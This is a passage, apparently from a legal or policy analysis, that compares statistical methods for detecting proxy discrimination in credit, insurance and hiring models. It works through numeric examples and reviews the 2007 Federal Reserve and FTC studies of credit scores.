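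Fagan does not say whether a negative correlation should count as negative, and mentions more than one way to measure importance. The hypothetical cases below, which are not Fagan's, show that these choices can determine which tool scores better.

### Proxies that cancel out

Suppose a lender is choosing between two scoring tools. Each tool has two inputs on a common scale and gives each input a fixed weight. White applicants average 0.8 higher than black applicants on one of tool A's inputs and 1.0 lower on the other. They average 0.2 and 0.1 higher on tool B's inputs. To simplify the arithmetic, the table uses each input's weight as its importance and the group difference in place of the correlation.

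| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1: weight × difference | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Input 2: weight × difference | 0.4 × −1.0 = −0.40 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Outcome gap (signs kept) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Unsigned total | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Tool A has no outcome gap, but its unsigned total is more than five times that of tool B. If the groups are the same size and each input has a standard deviation of 1, the correlations are half the differences, so using correlations instead of differences would halve the unsigned totals and leave the ranking unchanged.

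This is a serious problem for a measure meant to identify less discriminatory alternatives, because here the tool with the larger disparate impact gets the lower score. Keeping the signs does not fix the formula, because for a tool that adds up weighted inputs, the signed total is exactly the outcome gap, which the lender could have found by comparing average scores.

The unsigned total is still useful because effects that cancel out for a group may not cancel out for each person in it. A black applicant who does badly on tool A's first input and has only an average result on the second gets little benefit from other applicants' high results. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, make a similar point about policing. If a department lowers the risk scores of some members of a disadvantaged race until the racial averages match,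 the people whose scores it left alone are no better off. They cite *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that equal overall results are not a complete defense to a disparate-impact claim. A lender can therefore use an unsigned total to decide where to look, but it's a poor way to choose between tools A and B.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose a lender's model uses both zip code and an internal neighborhood code, and each zip code matches exactly one neighborhood code. Each input has a correlation of 0.6 with race, and together they account for 30 percent of the variation in repayment. If the model used only one of the two codes, the formula would give 0.6 × 0.30, or 0.18.

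With both copies, the result depends on how the analyst measures importance:

- If the analyst tests each input alone, each accounts for 30 percent, and the total doubles to 0.36.
- If the analyst removes one input at a time, R-squared does not fall, because the other copy supplies the missing information. Both inputs have zero importance, and the total is 0.
- If the analyst adds the inputs one at a time, the first raises R-squared by 0.30 and the second adds nothing. The total is 0.18, but all of it goes to whichever input came first.

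Fagan mentions both testing inputs separately and adding them one at a time, and notes that there are "a number of pitfalls". Fagan also says that a proxy has no indirect discriminatory effect if adding it to the model does not increase R-squared, and that employers will drop such an input anyway to save money. When two inputs are copies of each other, the claim about effect is true of either one while the other stays in the model, but not of the two together. An analyst who uses removal to measure importance should therefore repeat the test after each deletion and also remove closely related inputs as a group.

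Exact copies are rare, but partial overlap is normal in credit data, where income, debt and neighborhood all contain some of the same information. Because of this overlap, removing inputs one at a time makes each look less important than it would alone.

### How the choice of importance measure changes the ranking

Even without exact copies, different measures of importance can rank tools differently. For example, suppose Tools C and D each account for 49 percent of the variation in repayment. Tool C uses income, with a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.2 with race, and a neighborhood score, with a weight of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.6 with race. These two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Tool D uses only a credit score, with a weight of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.38 with race. Repayment and all the inputs have a standard deviation of 1.

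| Measure of importance | Income (C) | Neighborhood (C) | Total for C | Total for D | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient (the weight in the model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.266 | D |
| R-squared of the input alone | 0.423 | 0.303 | 0.266 | 0.186 | D |
| R-squared lost when the input is removed | 0.188 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.186 | C |
| Shapley value | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.186 | C |

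The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Here it divides R-squared among the inputs. The analyst adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R-squared across those orders. The shares always add up to the model's R-squared, and duplicate inputs get equal shares. The method requires a lot of calculation, since ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, but software can use shortcuts.

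Coefficients are easier to obtain, but they depend on the inputs' units. The coefficient for income is a thousand times larger if the analyst records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Putting all the inputs on a common scale, as in this example, avoids this problem.

Every effect in this example runs in the same direction, so the coefficient totals are proportional to the outcome gaps, and tool C has a slightly larger gap than tool D. Removal and Shapley values still favor tool C because they divide up the model's predictive success rather than its effect on a group's average score. A litigant who could choose the measure after seeing the totals could often get the answer they prefer, so both sides would need to agree on a measure beforehand.

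### Separate thresholds for association and influence

Multiplying the two measures can also give the same score to very different inputs. An input with a correlation of 0.9 and an importance of 0.1 scores 0.09, and so does one with a correlation of 0.1 and an importance of 0.9. The first is nearly a substitute for race but only occasionally affects a decision, while the second has little to do with race but drives most decisions. Datta and colleagues avoid this problem by setting separate thresholds for association and influence.

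They measure association with a version of mutual information that works in both directions:

association = 1 − (uncertainty about the step given race + uncertainty about race given the step) ÷ (uncertainty about both together)

The result is 1 if the step and race can each be inferred perfectly from the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the four zip codes in the bank example have equal populations and are completely segregated. The full zip code then has an association of only 0.5, because race can be inferred from it, but knowing a person's race only narrows the zip code to two. A step that sorts the zip codes into white and black areas has an association of 1, while a step that puts one white and one black area in each group has an association of 0. The measure therefore identifies the part of the zip code information that corresponds to race.

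To measure influence, the analyst picks two people at random, runs the program on one, and then replaces that person's result for the step in question with the other person's. Influence is the probability that the decision changes. In the example of the bank that hid its discrimination by making offers to lukewarm applicants in black areas, changing the type of area always reverses the decision. A randomly chosen second person has a 50 percent chance of living in the other type of area, so the influence is 0.5, and the association is 1.

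Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable conditions:

- A program that is influenced by race as an input has proxy use.
- Replacing race with a perfect predictor of race does not remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- A program whose inputs are all unrelated to race does not have proxy use.

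The conflict appears in a program that compares an applicant's recorded race with the race suggested by zip code, and refuses a loan if they differ. Race is an influential input, so the program has proxy use. If zip code predicts race perfectly, and the race it suggests replaces recorded race in the program, the two values always match and the program approves everyone. Under the second condition the program still has proxy use, but under the third and fourth it cannot, because its inputs no longer affect its decisions.

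Datta and colleagues therefore examine how the program is written, so two programs that always make the same decisions can, oddly, get different verdicts. Someone who wants to hide a proxy can also rewrite the code, and the method does not try to deal with deliberate evasion.

Datta and colleagues tested the method on the promotion exams behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about 118 New Haven firefighters. The city refused to promote anyone because too few minority candidates had qualified, and the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who sued. The overall promotion rule had an association with race of 0.044, but its branches for captains and lieutenants had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Datta and colleagues argue that the branches show a racial pattern that the overall rule obscures. With so few candidates, though, differences this small could be due to chance.

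A more convincing example is their repair of a decision tree trained on the Adult census data. The tree's first split was on relationship status, the strongest single proxy for sex in that data. Their software replaces parts of a tree with constants, each time choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least, until no step exceeds both thresholds. It kept the split on relationship status and replaced a later split on education. Relationship status then changed the prediction much less often, although it was still as strong a proxy for sex as before.

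### Searching for proxies in a linear model

The program-based method can miss a large number of weak proxies that have a strong effect together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson solved this problem for linear regression models. They look at "components", which contain any fraction of each weighted input, from none of it to all of it:

component P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, where each α is between 0 and 1

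Here the Xs are the inputs and the βs are the model's coefficients. Fractions matter because, for instance, all of one term plus half of another may follow race more closely than any combination of whole terms. Each component has two scores:

association = (correlation of P with the protected characteristic)²

influence = variance of P ÷ variance of the model's output

The whole model has an influence of 1, but a component's influence can be above 1 because other terms may cancel much of its variation. Yeom and colleagues also proved that variance, or a constant multiple of it, is the only measure of influence that meets three conditions: it is never negative, it is zero only for constants, and the influence of two uncorrelated components together is the sum of their separate influences.

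The software searches for the most influential component whose association with race reaches a chosen threshold. It cannot check components one at a time because there are infinitely many, so it uses geometry. Each component is represented by an arrow whose length is its standard deviation and whose angle to the arrow for race represents its correlation with race. Components with enough association lie inside two cones around the race arrow, one for positive correlation and one for negative. The software finds the longest arrow in each cone.

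This exact search can be difficult, so Yeom and colleagues also offer a faster one. It replaces the length of the combined arrow with the sum of the lengths of its parts, which is never smaller. If this overestimate is below the influence threshold, the model has no proxies of the specified strength. If it is above the threshold, the result may be a false alarm. In the researchers' tests on two policing datasets, both searches took less than a second.

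One dataset came from the Strategic Subject List, a Chicago Police Department model that estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting as either victim or perpetrator. Yeom and colleagues removed incomplete records and people outside the racial and gender categories they compared, which left 290,085 people. They did not have the model, so they trained a linear substitute on its eight inputs. With an association threshold of 0.01, the most influential component had an influence of 0.88. At 0.03 the maximum was 0.11, and at 0.05 it was below 0.01. They recommend thresholds no higher than about 0.05 for both scores, and by that standard the substitute showed no proxy use of race. But it accounted for only about 80 percent of the variation in the real scores, so the original model could have used proxies that the substitute did not capture.

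The other dataset combined census and crime figures for 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues trained a simple model to predict violent crime from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. They used the percentage of black residents minus the percentage of white residents as the protected characteristic. The strongest association between any single input and this difference was 0.73. A component made from 58 inputs had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, so testing inputs individually would have missed the strongest proxy.

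They also found that the model's predictions had a higher association with race (0.65) than actual crime rates did (0.48), and concluded that the model amplified the bias. Part of that increase is probably arithmetic, because a regression's predictions leave out the random variation in crime rates, so the same racial pattern makes up a larger share of the variation that remains.

Another component of the crime model had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. Overlapping inputs can produce very large influence values. If a model gives an input a weight of 3 and an exact copy of it a weight of −2, it makes the same predictions as a model that uses the input once with a weight of 1, but it contains a component with an influence of 9. An analyst should therefore check for near-duplicate inputs before treating a very high influence as evidence of discrimination.

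The search handles ordinary duplicates better than Fagan's formula because a component can include both copies. It also agrees with the unsigned total about tools A and B. If the groups are the same size and the inputs are unrelated within each group, tool A's second input has an association of 0.25 and an influence of 0.48, while no component of tool B has an association above about 0.013. At thresholds of 0.05, tool A fails and tool B passes, although only tool B has an outcome gap. Yeom and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of result because they regard proxy use as a stricter standard than equal averages.

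Some proxies may be justified, so Yeom and colleagues' method lets the analyst exempt one input. A component that is a proxy is exempt if it is no longer a proxy once that input is removed, and if it was not much more closely associated with race than the input alone. The second condition matters because an input unrelated to race can turn a permitted input into a much stronger proxy when the model combines them. When Yeom and colleagues exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033. Exempting a single input in the crime model made little difference, because the other 89 inputs included close substitutes.

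### Distance from a price without proxy discrimination

Insurance researchers instead compare the price a customer pays with one that does not depend on inferring the customer's group. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, start with the expected cost of a customer's claims, given both the ordinary inputs and the protected characteristic. If an insurer deletes the characteristic and fits the most accurate model it can, the new price is an average of the expected costs for each group, weighted by the probability that a customer with those inputs belongs to that group. The new price therefore still depends, in effect, on inferring the customer's group.

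A price avoids proxy discrimination, on their definition, if it uses the same weights for everyone:

price = c + v₁ × (expected cost if in group 1) + v₂ × (expected cost if in group 2) + …

The constant c and the weights v cannot vary with the customer's inputs, and the weights cannot be negative or add up to more than 1. The proxy discrimination score, PD, measures how far actual prices are from the closest set of prices of this kind:

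PD = average squared distance from the closest permitted prices ÷ variance of actual prices

In their main example, a risk factor X is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a customer's probability of belonging to group 1 is also X. Expected claims are 0.5 + X for group 0 and 1.5 + X for group 1. The most accurate price calculated without group membership is 0.5 + 2X. Half of that slope reflects the risk factor, and the other half comes from using X to predict the group. The permitted price closest to this one is 1 + X. Under the most accurate price, a customer with X = 0.9 pays 2.3 instead of the permitted 1.9, and one with X = 0.1 pays 0.7 instead of 1.1.

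Three prices with the same average show what the score adds to a simple comparison of groups:

| Price | Gap between the groups' average prices | Share of price variation associated with group | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + X | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 + 2X | 0.67 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3X | 1.00 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

The price 3X is less accurate than 0.5 + 2X and penalizes group 1 more, so it makes sense that it scores higher. The share of variation associated with group membership cannot distinguish the three prices. Group 1 still pays more on average when PD is zero, because its members tend to have higher values of X, and the definition treats X as a legitimate reason to charge more.

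Because of the same feature, PD handles the sickle-cell example better than Fagan's formula does. Once a genetic test has shown whether someone has the disease, race adds nothing to the prediction, so a price based on the most accurate prediction has a PD of zero. The disadvantage is that a credit score that reflects past discrimination could also have a PD of zero, if race did not help predict repayment once the lender knew the score.

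PD can also be high for reasons unrelated to any protected characteristic. If an insurer set prices by lottery, the prices would be uncorrelated with expected claims, and PD would be 1, the maximum. Lindholm and colleagues defend this by arguing that any price differences that do not reflect costs are undesirable. That may be reasonable for insurance, but it means that a high score alone is not evidence of proxy discrimination. An auditor also has to check whether the excess charges fall more heavily on one group.

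To find the inputs responsible, Lindholm and colleagues subtract the closest permitted price from each customer's actual price, which gives 0.4 for the customer with X = 0.9. They then calculate how much of the variation in these differences each input accounts for on its own, and how much would disappear if that input were averaged out. When inputs are correlated, these shares may not add up to the total, but an analyst who needs shares that do can use Shapley values. Lindholm and colleagues applied the method to a large motor insurer's records, covering 165,511 years of exposure and 41,608 claims. Proxy discrimination was substantial for one ethnic group, and younger drivers in one group were among those it affected most.

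Fagan mentions a related method by the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. An analyst includes race when fitting the model, so that the other coefficients do not absorb its effect, and then sets the coefficient for race to zero when making predictions. In the insurance example, this reduces the slope for X from 2 to 1, the same slope as in the closest permitted price. Fagan notes research showing that the method often requires race to be independent of the other inputs, and prefers to rank tools without correcting them. But a reliable ranking also has to separate an input's own effect from its effect as a proxy for race, and the multiply-and-add formula does not do this.

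### Non-linear models and individual decisions

Most of these methods measure averages across a population, while a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, offer a logical test for any linear or non-linear classifier with yes-or-no inputs. The test looks for a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision regardless of their other inputs, then checks whether everyone who could realistically share those facts belongs to the same protected group.

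Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a fictional man whom a model trained on German credit data classifies as a good risk. The facts that guarantee this result include being single and wanting a car loan, but not gender. However, the dataset contains no single women who wanted car loans, so the explanation applies only to men, and they count it as proxy discrimination. They classify a decision as biased only if every minimal explanation for it either mentions the protected characteristic or involves this kind of proxy discrimination.

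The test depends heavily on what the analyst treats as impossible. Single women do borrow money to buy cars, and one such woman in the dataset would have invalidated the rule. The result is also all or nothing, so a set of facts that applies to men 99 percent of the time would pass. The method is therefore useful for finding almost perfect proxies but much less useful for Fagan's comparison between tools.

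### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the tool | Information about groups | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan's formula | Inputs and outcomes, or the tool's decisions | Each person's group | Any with a manageable list of inputs |
| Datta and colleagues | The program's code | Each person's group | Those that divide into readable steps, such as decision trees |
| Yeom and colleagues | The coefficients, or a linear substitute | Each person's group | Linear regression |
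| Lindholm and colleagues | The prices and the inputs | Each person's group, plus claims data | Any that produces a number |
| Sonna and Grastien | Ability to test every relevant combination of inputs | Rules linking inputs to groups | Any with yes-or-no inputs |

None of these methods needs a theory of how race causes differences in income, neighborhood or repayment. When Datta and colleagues say a step has a causal influence, they mean only that changing it inside the program changes the decision. Working without such a theory makes the methods easier to apply, but it means they cannot determine whether an association with race results from past discrimination.

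Most of these measures are difficult to apply to large neural networks. Datta and colleagues wrote that deep learning would probably require new ways of dividing a model into steps. Fagan's formula is also difficult to apply to a language model that reads a whole résumé, because a résumé is not a short list of inputs with separate correlations. Lindholm and colleagues' score is easier to adapt because it uses the model's final scores, not its internal workings. A lender or employer would still have to estimate the expected outcome for each group from the same documents, which means using race or sex to build the comparison model.

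## Checking a tool by adding or removing a variable

Because scoring every input separately can produce errors, Fagan also suggests two quicker checks on a whole tool. In the first, the analyst adds the protected characteristic to the model and sees how much more of the outcome the model explains. In the second, the analyst removes an input and sees whether the model becomes less accurate. Ordinary software can run both checks, but the first tends to rank tools in the wrong order, and in the second, most of a proxy's effect can remain after the proxy is removed.

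### The cumulative R-squared test

Fagan calls the first check a "Cumulative R-squared" analysis and applies it to the digital-footprint model. The analyst regresses loan repayment on the model's inputs and gets an R-squared of 65 percent. Adding race to the regression raises R-squared to 70 percent, and Fagan concludes that race explains 5 percent of repayment in this model. If adding race to the credit-score model raises R-squared by more than 5 points, the digital-footprint model is the less discriminatory alternative. Fagan also suggests that the law could cap the rise at about 5 points.

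Statisticians call this rise the semi-partial R-squared of race. Fagan explains in a footnote that it is the share of the variation in repayment that race accounts for and the other inputs do not. It therefore does not measure how race works through those inputs, which is what proxy power is supposed to measure.

### Why a smaller rise can mean stronger proxies

The difficulty follows from standard regression arithmetic, although Fagan does not discuss it. Suppose an analyst predicts repayment from race alone and gets an R-squared of 8 percent. Part of that 8 percent overlaps with what the tool's inputs already account for, and the rest appears as the rise:

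what race accounts for alone = rise when race is added + part shared with the inputs

The left side depends only on the borrowers and whether they repaid, so it is the same for every tool the lender might use on them. A smaller rise must therefore mean a larger shared part. Here are three hypothetical tools with the same accuracy:

| | Tool E | Tool F | Tool G |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared of the inputs | 65% | 65% | 65% |
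| R-squared with race added | 70% | 66% | 73% |
| Rise | 5 points | 1 point | 8 points |
| Part shared with the inputs | 3 points | 7 points | 0 points |
| Rank on the cumulative test | Second | First | Last |

Tool G's inputs are unrelated to race, and it gives black and white borrowers the same average score. Because its inputs capture none of the 8 percent of variation in repayment that race explains, adding race raises R-squared by the full 8 points, and tool G ranks last. Tool F ranks first, although its inputs carry nearly all of the racial difference in repayment.

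In another footnote, Fagan suggests finding a model's indirect effect by subtracting direct effects from total effects, which points to the opposite ranking. If the rise is the direct effect and 8 is the total, the indirect effects are 3, 7 and 0, and tool G is the best of the three.

However, a large shared part doesn't prove that a tool relies on proxies, because R-squared can be the same whether or not it does. Tool F's inputs might accurately measure income and debt, and differences in income and debt might be why repayment differs by race. Or its inputs might predict repayment only because they reveal race.

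### The divorce example

Fagan's example of divorced borrowers shows the problem most clearly. The bank's two inputs, surname changes and joint bank accounts, each account for half of the variation in default, so the model's R-squared is 100 percent. A statistician then adds marital status, which explains default completely, and the predictive power of the other two inputs falls to zero. Fagan uses this to show what a proxy is. But adding marital status doesn't raise R-squared, which was already 100 percent, so a tool made entirely of proxies gets the best possible result on the cumulative test.

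The example cannot work as stated, because if the two inputs and marital status can each predict default perfectly, they contain the same information and a regression cannot separate their contributions. It does work in a milder version, where marital status accounts for 20 percent of the variation in default and the two inputs predict default only because they reveal marital status. If the inputs capture 90 percent of the variation in marital status, they account for 18 percent of the variation in default, and adding marital status raises that figure by 2 points. If they capture only half, they account for 10 percent and the rise is 10 points, so the better proxies again produce the smaller rise.

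The bank's replacement input in the example, a history of military service, has a similar flaw. It is unrelated to marital status, yet each of the two accounts for all of the variation in default. This is impossible, because the shares explained by two unrelated variables cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Fagan concedes in a footnote that a bank is unlikely to discover such an input and that military service would probably correlate with marital status. The same limit applies to real tools. If race accounts for 8 percent of the variation in repayment, a tool whose inputs are unrelated to race can account for at most 92 percent. Predictions in ordinary lending are far from perfect and fall well below that limit, but the limit becomes tighter as the characteristic becomes a better predictor.

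### What the rise does measure

In the footnote that defines the rise in R-squared for the cumulative test, Fagan writes that the size of the rise "depends on context and requires careful analysis", and warns that adding race may raise R-squared more in a model with few variables than in one with many. This is part of the same problem, because a model with few inputs usually leaves more variation for race to explain, whether or not those inputs are proxies.

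The rise is still useful because, in an ordinary regression, it shows that the model's predictions are too high on average for one group and too low for another. If the average error were the same for each group, the rise would be zero. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found errors in both directions. Recent immigrants repaid better than their credit scores implied. Black borrowers fell seriously behind on their accounts more often than other borrowers with similar scores, although the researchers lacked data on wealth, employment and education that might have accounted for the difference.

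If a lender used these scores, adding race or recent immigration status should improve its predictions, but for opposite reasons. The scores underrate recent immigrants, so a gain in accuracy would reveal a real disadvantage to them. For black borrowers, a gain would mean that the scores understate the average difference in repayment, and that a lender who also used race would treat them worse. Under the cumulative test, both gains count against the tool. An analyst who finds a gain should therefore check which group's results the tool overestimates.

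Sometimes the rise is larger than the part race accounts for alone, which makes the shared part negative. Suppose two groups repay equally well on average, so race alone accounts for nothing. Income has a correlation of 0.5 with repayment and 0.4 with race. Income alone gives an R-squared of 25 percent, and adding race increases it to 29.8 percent, because the lower-income group repays better than its incomes would predict. The shared part is then −4.8 points. A real share can't be negative, so the shared part is best treated as the result of a subtraction. The rise would still be a useful warning here, because a tool based on income alone underrates the poorer group.

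### Yes-or-no outcomes

The formula for McFadden's R-squared, the substitute for yes-or-no outcomes such as default, is:

McFadden's R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the inputs ÷ log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the outcomes that occurred. It contains no squared errors, so it does not produce a share of variance.

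Ordinary R-squared can be higher or lower than McFadden's R-squared. If two groups are the same size, and 90 percent of one repays but only 10 percent of the other does, group membership has an ordinary R-squared of 0.64 and a McFadden's R-squared of 0.53. If the repayment rates are 90 and 80 percent, the figures are 0.020 and 0.024. A 5-point rise on one scale is therefore not equivalent to a 5-point rise on the other. The sum used for tools E, F and G also may not hold exactly under McFadden's R-squared, because the rise can exceed what race accounts for alone even when the inputs are unrelated to race.

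### Whether an input keeps its own predictive power

Researchers who study credit scores have also added the protected characteristic to the model, but they then check how the weight on the original input changes. If that input was useful partly as a proxy for race, its weight should fall once the model includes race.

Suppose a lender rates neighborhoods from 0 to 10. Among borrowers of the same race, each extra point goes with $30 more in repayment. Among borrowers from equally rated neighborhoods, white borrowers repay $200 more than black borrowers on average. With each extra point, the share of borrowers who are white rises by 5 percentage points. A regression that leaves out race will give each point a weight of $40:

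weight without race = weight with race + (racial difference in repayment × change in white share per point)

40 = 30 + (200 × 0.05)

A quarter of the rating's weight is therefore a proxy effect. This check gives the right answer in the divorce example, because surname changes and joint accounts lose all their predictive power when the statistician adds marital status.

This approach fits the definition of proxy discrimination that the law professors Prince and Schwarcz give in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They treat it as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral-looking practice is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group. The practice can be useful in this way because the decision-maker wants to harm the group, or because the protected characteristic helps predict a legitimate goal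 and other available data cannot capture the same information more directly. Tschantz's survey calls this "capacity induced use", meaning that a tool uses an input because of what the input reveals about the characteristic.

Prince and Schwarcz, like Hellman, give the example of a life insurer that uses Facebook groups, and their example shows how the check can tell which of two characteristics a variable is a proxy for. The insurer charges more to members of a group that promotes testing African Americans for BRCA variants, which greatly increase the risk of some cancers. If the analyst adds genetic risk to the model, group membership probably stops predicting claims. If the analyst adds race instead, membership should predict claims about as well as before, provided that income, access to health care and similar inputs account for racial differences in life expectancy. The insurer is therefore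 using group membership as a proxy for genes but not for race, even though its prices fall more heavily on black customers.

The check requires accurate data on the characteristic. If the analyst has only estimates of race, some of race's predictive power may stay with the input, and the proxy effect will look smaller than it is.

### Two studies of credit scores

In 2003, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study whether credit scores acted as proxies for race and other characteristics. Both agencies reported in 2007. Their figures are old but show how the check works on real records.

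The Federal Reserve used the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, drawn in June 2003 and updated in December 2004, and matched them with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. Its staff built their own credit-scoring model and re-estimated it using people of only one race. Race does not vary within such a sample, so an input cannot gain weight by predicting it. The scores barely changed, and the Federal Reserve concluded that none of the model's inputs was a substantial proxy for race or ethnicity.

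When the staff did the same with age, the scores of older people rose, and those of younger people and recent immigrants fell. The staff traced this to length of credit history, which had been acting partly as a proxy for age. Length of credit history also predicted repayment among people of similar age, so dropping it would have made the model less accurate. The staff suggested keeping it but using its weight from the age-neutral model, which removes the proxy effect without losing the rest of the information.

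Re-estimating the model tests where the inputs' weights come from, not whether the resulting scores are equal. The Federal Reserve found that few individual inputs correlated with demographic characteristics, but average credit scores still differed substantially by race. Re-estimation can also give a different result from the cumulative test. The credit-scoring model does well on whether its inputs gain weight from race, but black borrowers' repayment still differed from that of others with similar scores, which would count against the model on the cumulative test.

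The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) examined car insurance, where companies use credit history to predict the cost of claims. The agency used data for 2000 and 2001 from five insurers with 27 percent of the market, according to the trade news site insideARM. It first calculated how much each group's predicted costs changed when insurers used the scores. It then repeated the calculation with controls for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, and treated the difference as the proxy effect:

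| | Increase without controls | Increase with controls | Proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 10% | 8.9% | 1.1 points |
| Hispanics | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.7 points |

The proxy effect was therefore about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics. The scores also predicted claims within each minority group, which they could not have done if they were only a proxy for race. Some ordinary inputs, such as how long a customer had been with the insurer, had proxy effects of a similar relative size.

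The racial differences in scores were much larger than the proxy effect. The lowest tenth of scores included 26 percent of African Americans, and the highest tenth only 3 percent. The median African American was at the 23rd percentile, and controlling for age, gender and neighborhood income raised that only to the 27th. The FTC tried to build a score that would narrow these differences and still predict claims well. It added racial controls while building one version, used only non-Hispanic white customers to build another, and in a third gave less weight to inputs that differed greatly by race. No version did both, though the agency said this did not prove such a score was impossible. The first two approaches mainly remove proxy effects, and the proxy effect was small, so they could not have narrowed the gap much.

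One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", as insideARM reported. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), consumer advocates accused the FTC of downplaying the racial effects it had found and argued that other factors might explain the link between credit scores and claims. The FTC itself said it did not have enough evidence to determine why the scores predicted claims. The disagreement was partly over which number mattered, since the advocates were concerned about the full 10 percent increase, while the FTC based its conclusion about proxies on the 1.1 points.

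The Federal Reserve's economists later described their study in a journal article, *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, and Calvin Bradford wrote a response listing what he considered its flaws. Later research examined other characteristics. Prince and Schwarcz cite a 2017 study, coauthored by Schwarcz, that found no sign that one car insurer's credit-based scores were a proxy for income.

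### Removing an input

Fagan's second check leads to the rule that a proxy should be removed if the model is just as accurate without it. In one example, an employer uses a model to predict how much profit each candidate will bring in. When the model includes undergraduate major, which correlates with sex, it recommends 60 men and 40 women for 100 jobs. Without major, it recommends 50 of each. The predicted profit is $20 million in both cases, so Fagan says the employer must remove major.

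Equal predicted profits do not show that the two models are equally accurate, because the predictions come from the models themselves. A model that predicted $200,000 for every candidate would reach the same total. Fagan's fuller instructions are to test both models on current or past employees whose actual contribution to profit is known. In a footnote, Fagan suggests comparing the average difference between actual and predicted profit. The analyst should square these differences or ignore their signs, or overestimates would cancel underestimates. Fagan also warns that the test assumes future employees will resemble past ones.

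A more basic problem is that other inputs can substitute for a proxy that is removed. Suppose zip code and high school each have a correlation of 0.8 with race, and predict repayment only because race does. Race has a correlation of 0.4 with repayment, and every variable has a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses both inputs gives each a weight of about 0.20 and has an R-squared of 12.5 percent. If the lender removes zip code and refits the model, the weight on high school rises to 0.32 and R-squared falls to 10.2 percent. Removing one of the two proxies shrinks the racial gap in average scores by only 18 percent.

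When a tool has hundreds of inputs, removing one can reduce accuracy and the gap too little to notice. Prince and Schwarcz argue that this is almost inevitable when the protected characteristic is a useful predictor and nothing else contains the same information. A model that cannot use genetic test results or family history may infer the same risk from television viewing, spending or location data.

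How to prevent this depends on why the characteristic predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three situations:

- **The characteristic causes the outcome.** People with the gene for Huntington's disease almost always develop it. No other data can replace this information, so a model that cannot use the gene will give weight to anything that reveals it, such as visits to a support group's website.
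- **The characteristic stands in for something nobody can measure well.** Sex helps predict car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Proxies for sex will remain useful until insurers have better measures of careful driving, such as devices that record sudden stops.
- **The characteristic stands in for something the model could have used.** If a job favors tall people but the employer has no data on height, a model might use Netflix viewing to infer sex, and sex to infer height. Adding height to the model makes this detour unnecessary.

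In the last two situations, adding a better input may do more good than removing a proxy. But this reduces privacy, because the decision-maker has to collect more information about everyone. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that this is always worthwhile.

The removal rule also does nothing about proxies that predict well. In the divorce example, deleting surname changes and joint accounts would leave the bank with no predictive power, so it could keep both until someone found an equally accurate substitute.

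### Fitting the model with race and predicting without it

Pope and Sydnor's method keeps an input in the model while removing its proxy effect. The analyst fits the model with race included, then predicts without using each person's own value for race, usually by giving everyone the population average.

In the neighborhood example, the method changes the weight on each point of the rating from $40 to $30. Suppose that 70 percent of borrowers are white, the average rating is 5, and black borrowers in neighborhoods rated 0 repay $1,000 on average. The predictions are then:

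| Neighborhood rating | Model that leaves out race | Pope and Sydnor's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,170 | $1,200 |
| 5 | $1,290 | $1,290 |
| 8 | $1,410 | $1,380 |

Using the population average matters because if the analyst instead set the race term to zero, with black borrowers coded as zero, every prediction in this example would be $140 lower. The ranking of borrowers would not change, but the lender would underestimate repayment overall. The correction is more complicated in nonlinear models.

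The method does not equalize average scores. White borrowers in this example still tend to live in higher-rated neighborhoods, and the model still gives them a $30 advantage for each rating point. If past discrimination explains where people live, its effect remains in the predictions.

Prince and Schwarcz think the approach is promising but list several practical obstacles. The lender has to collect data on race and measure how well race predicts repayment, which could tempt it to discriminate on purpose. Regulators may not have the expertise to check the work, especially for complex models. A law that required the method might also face a constitutional challenge, because it would make companies use race to remove the effects of race.

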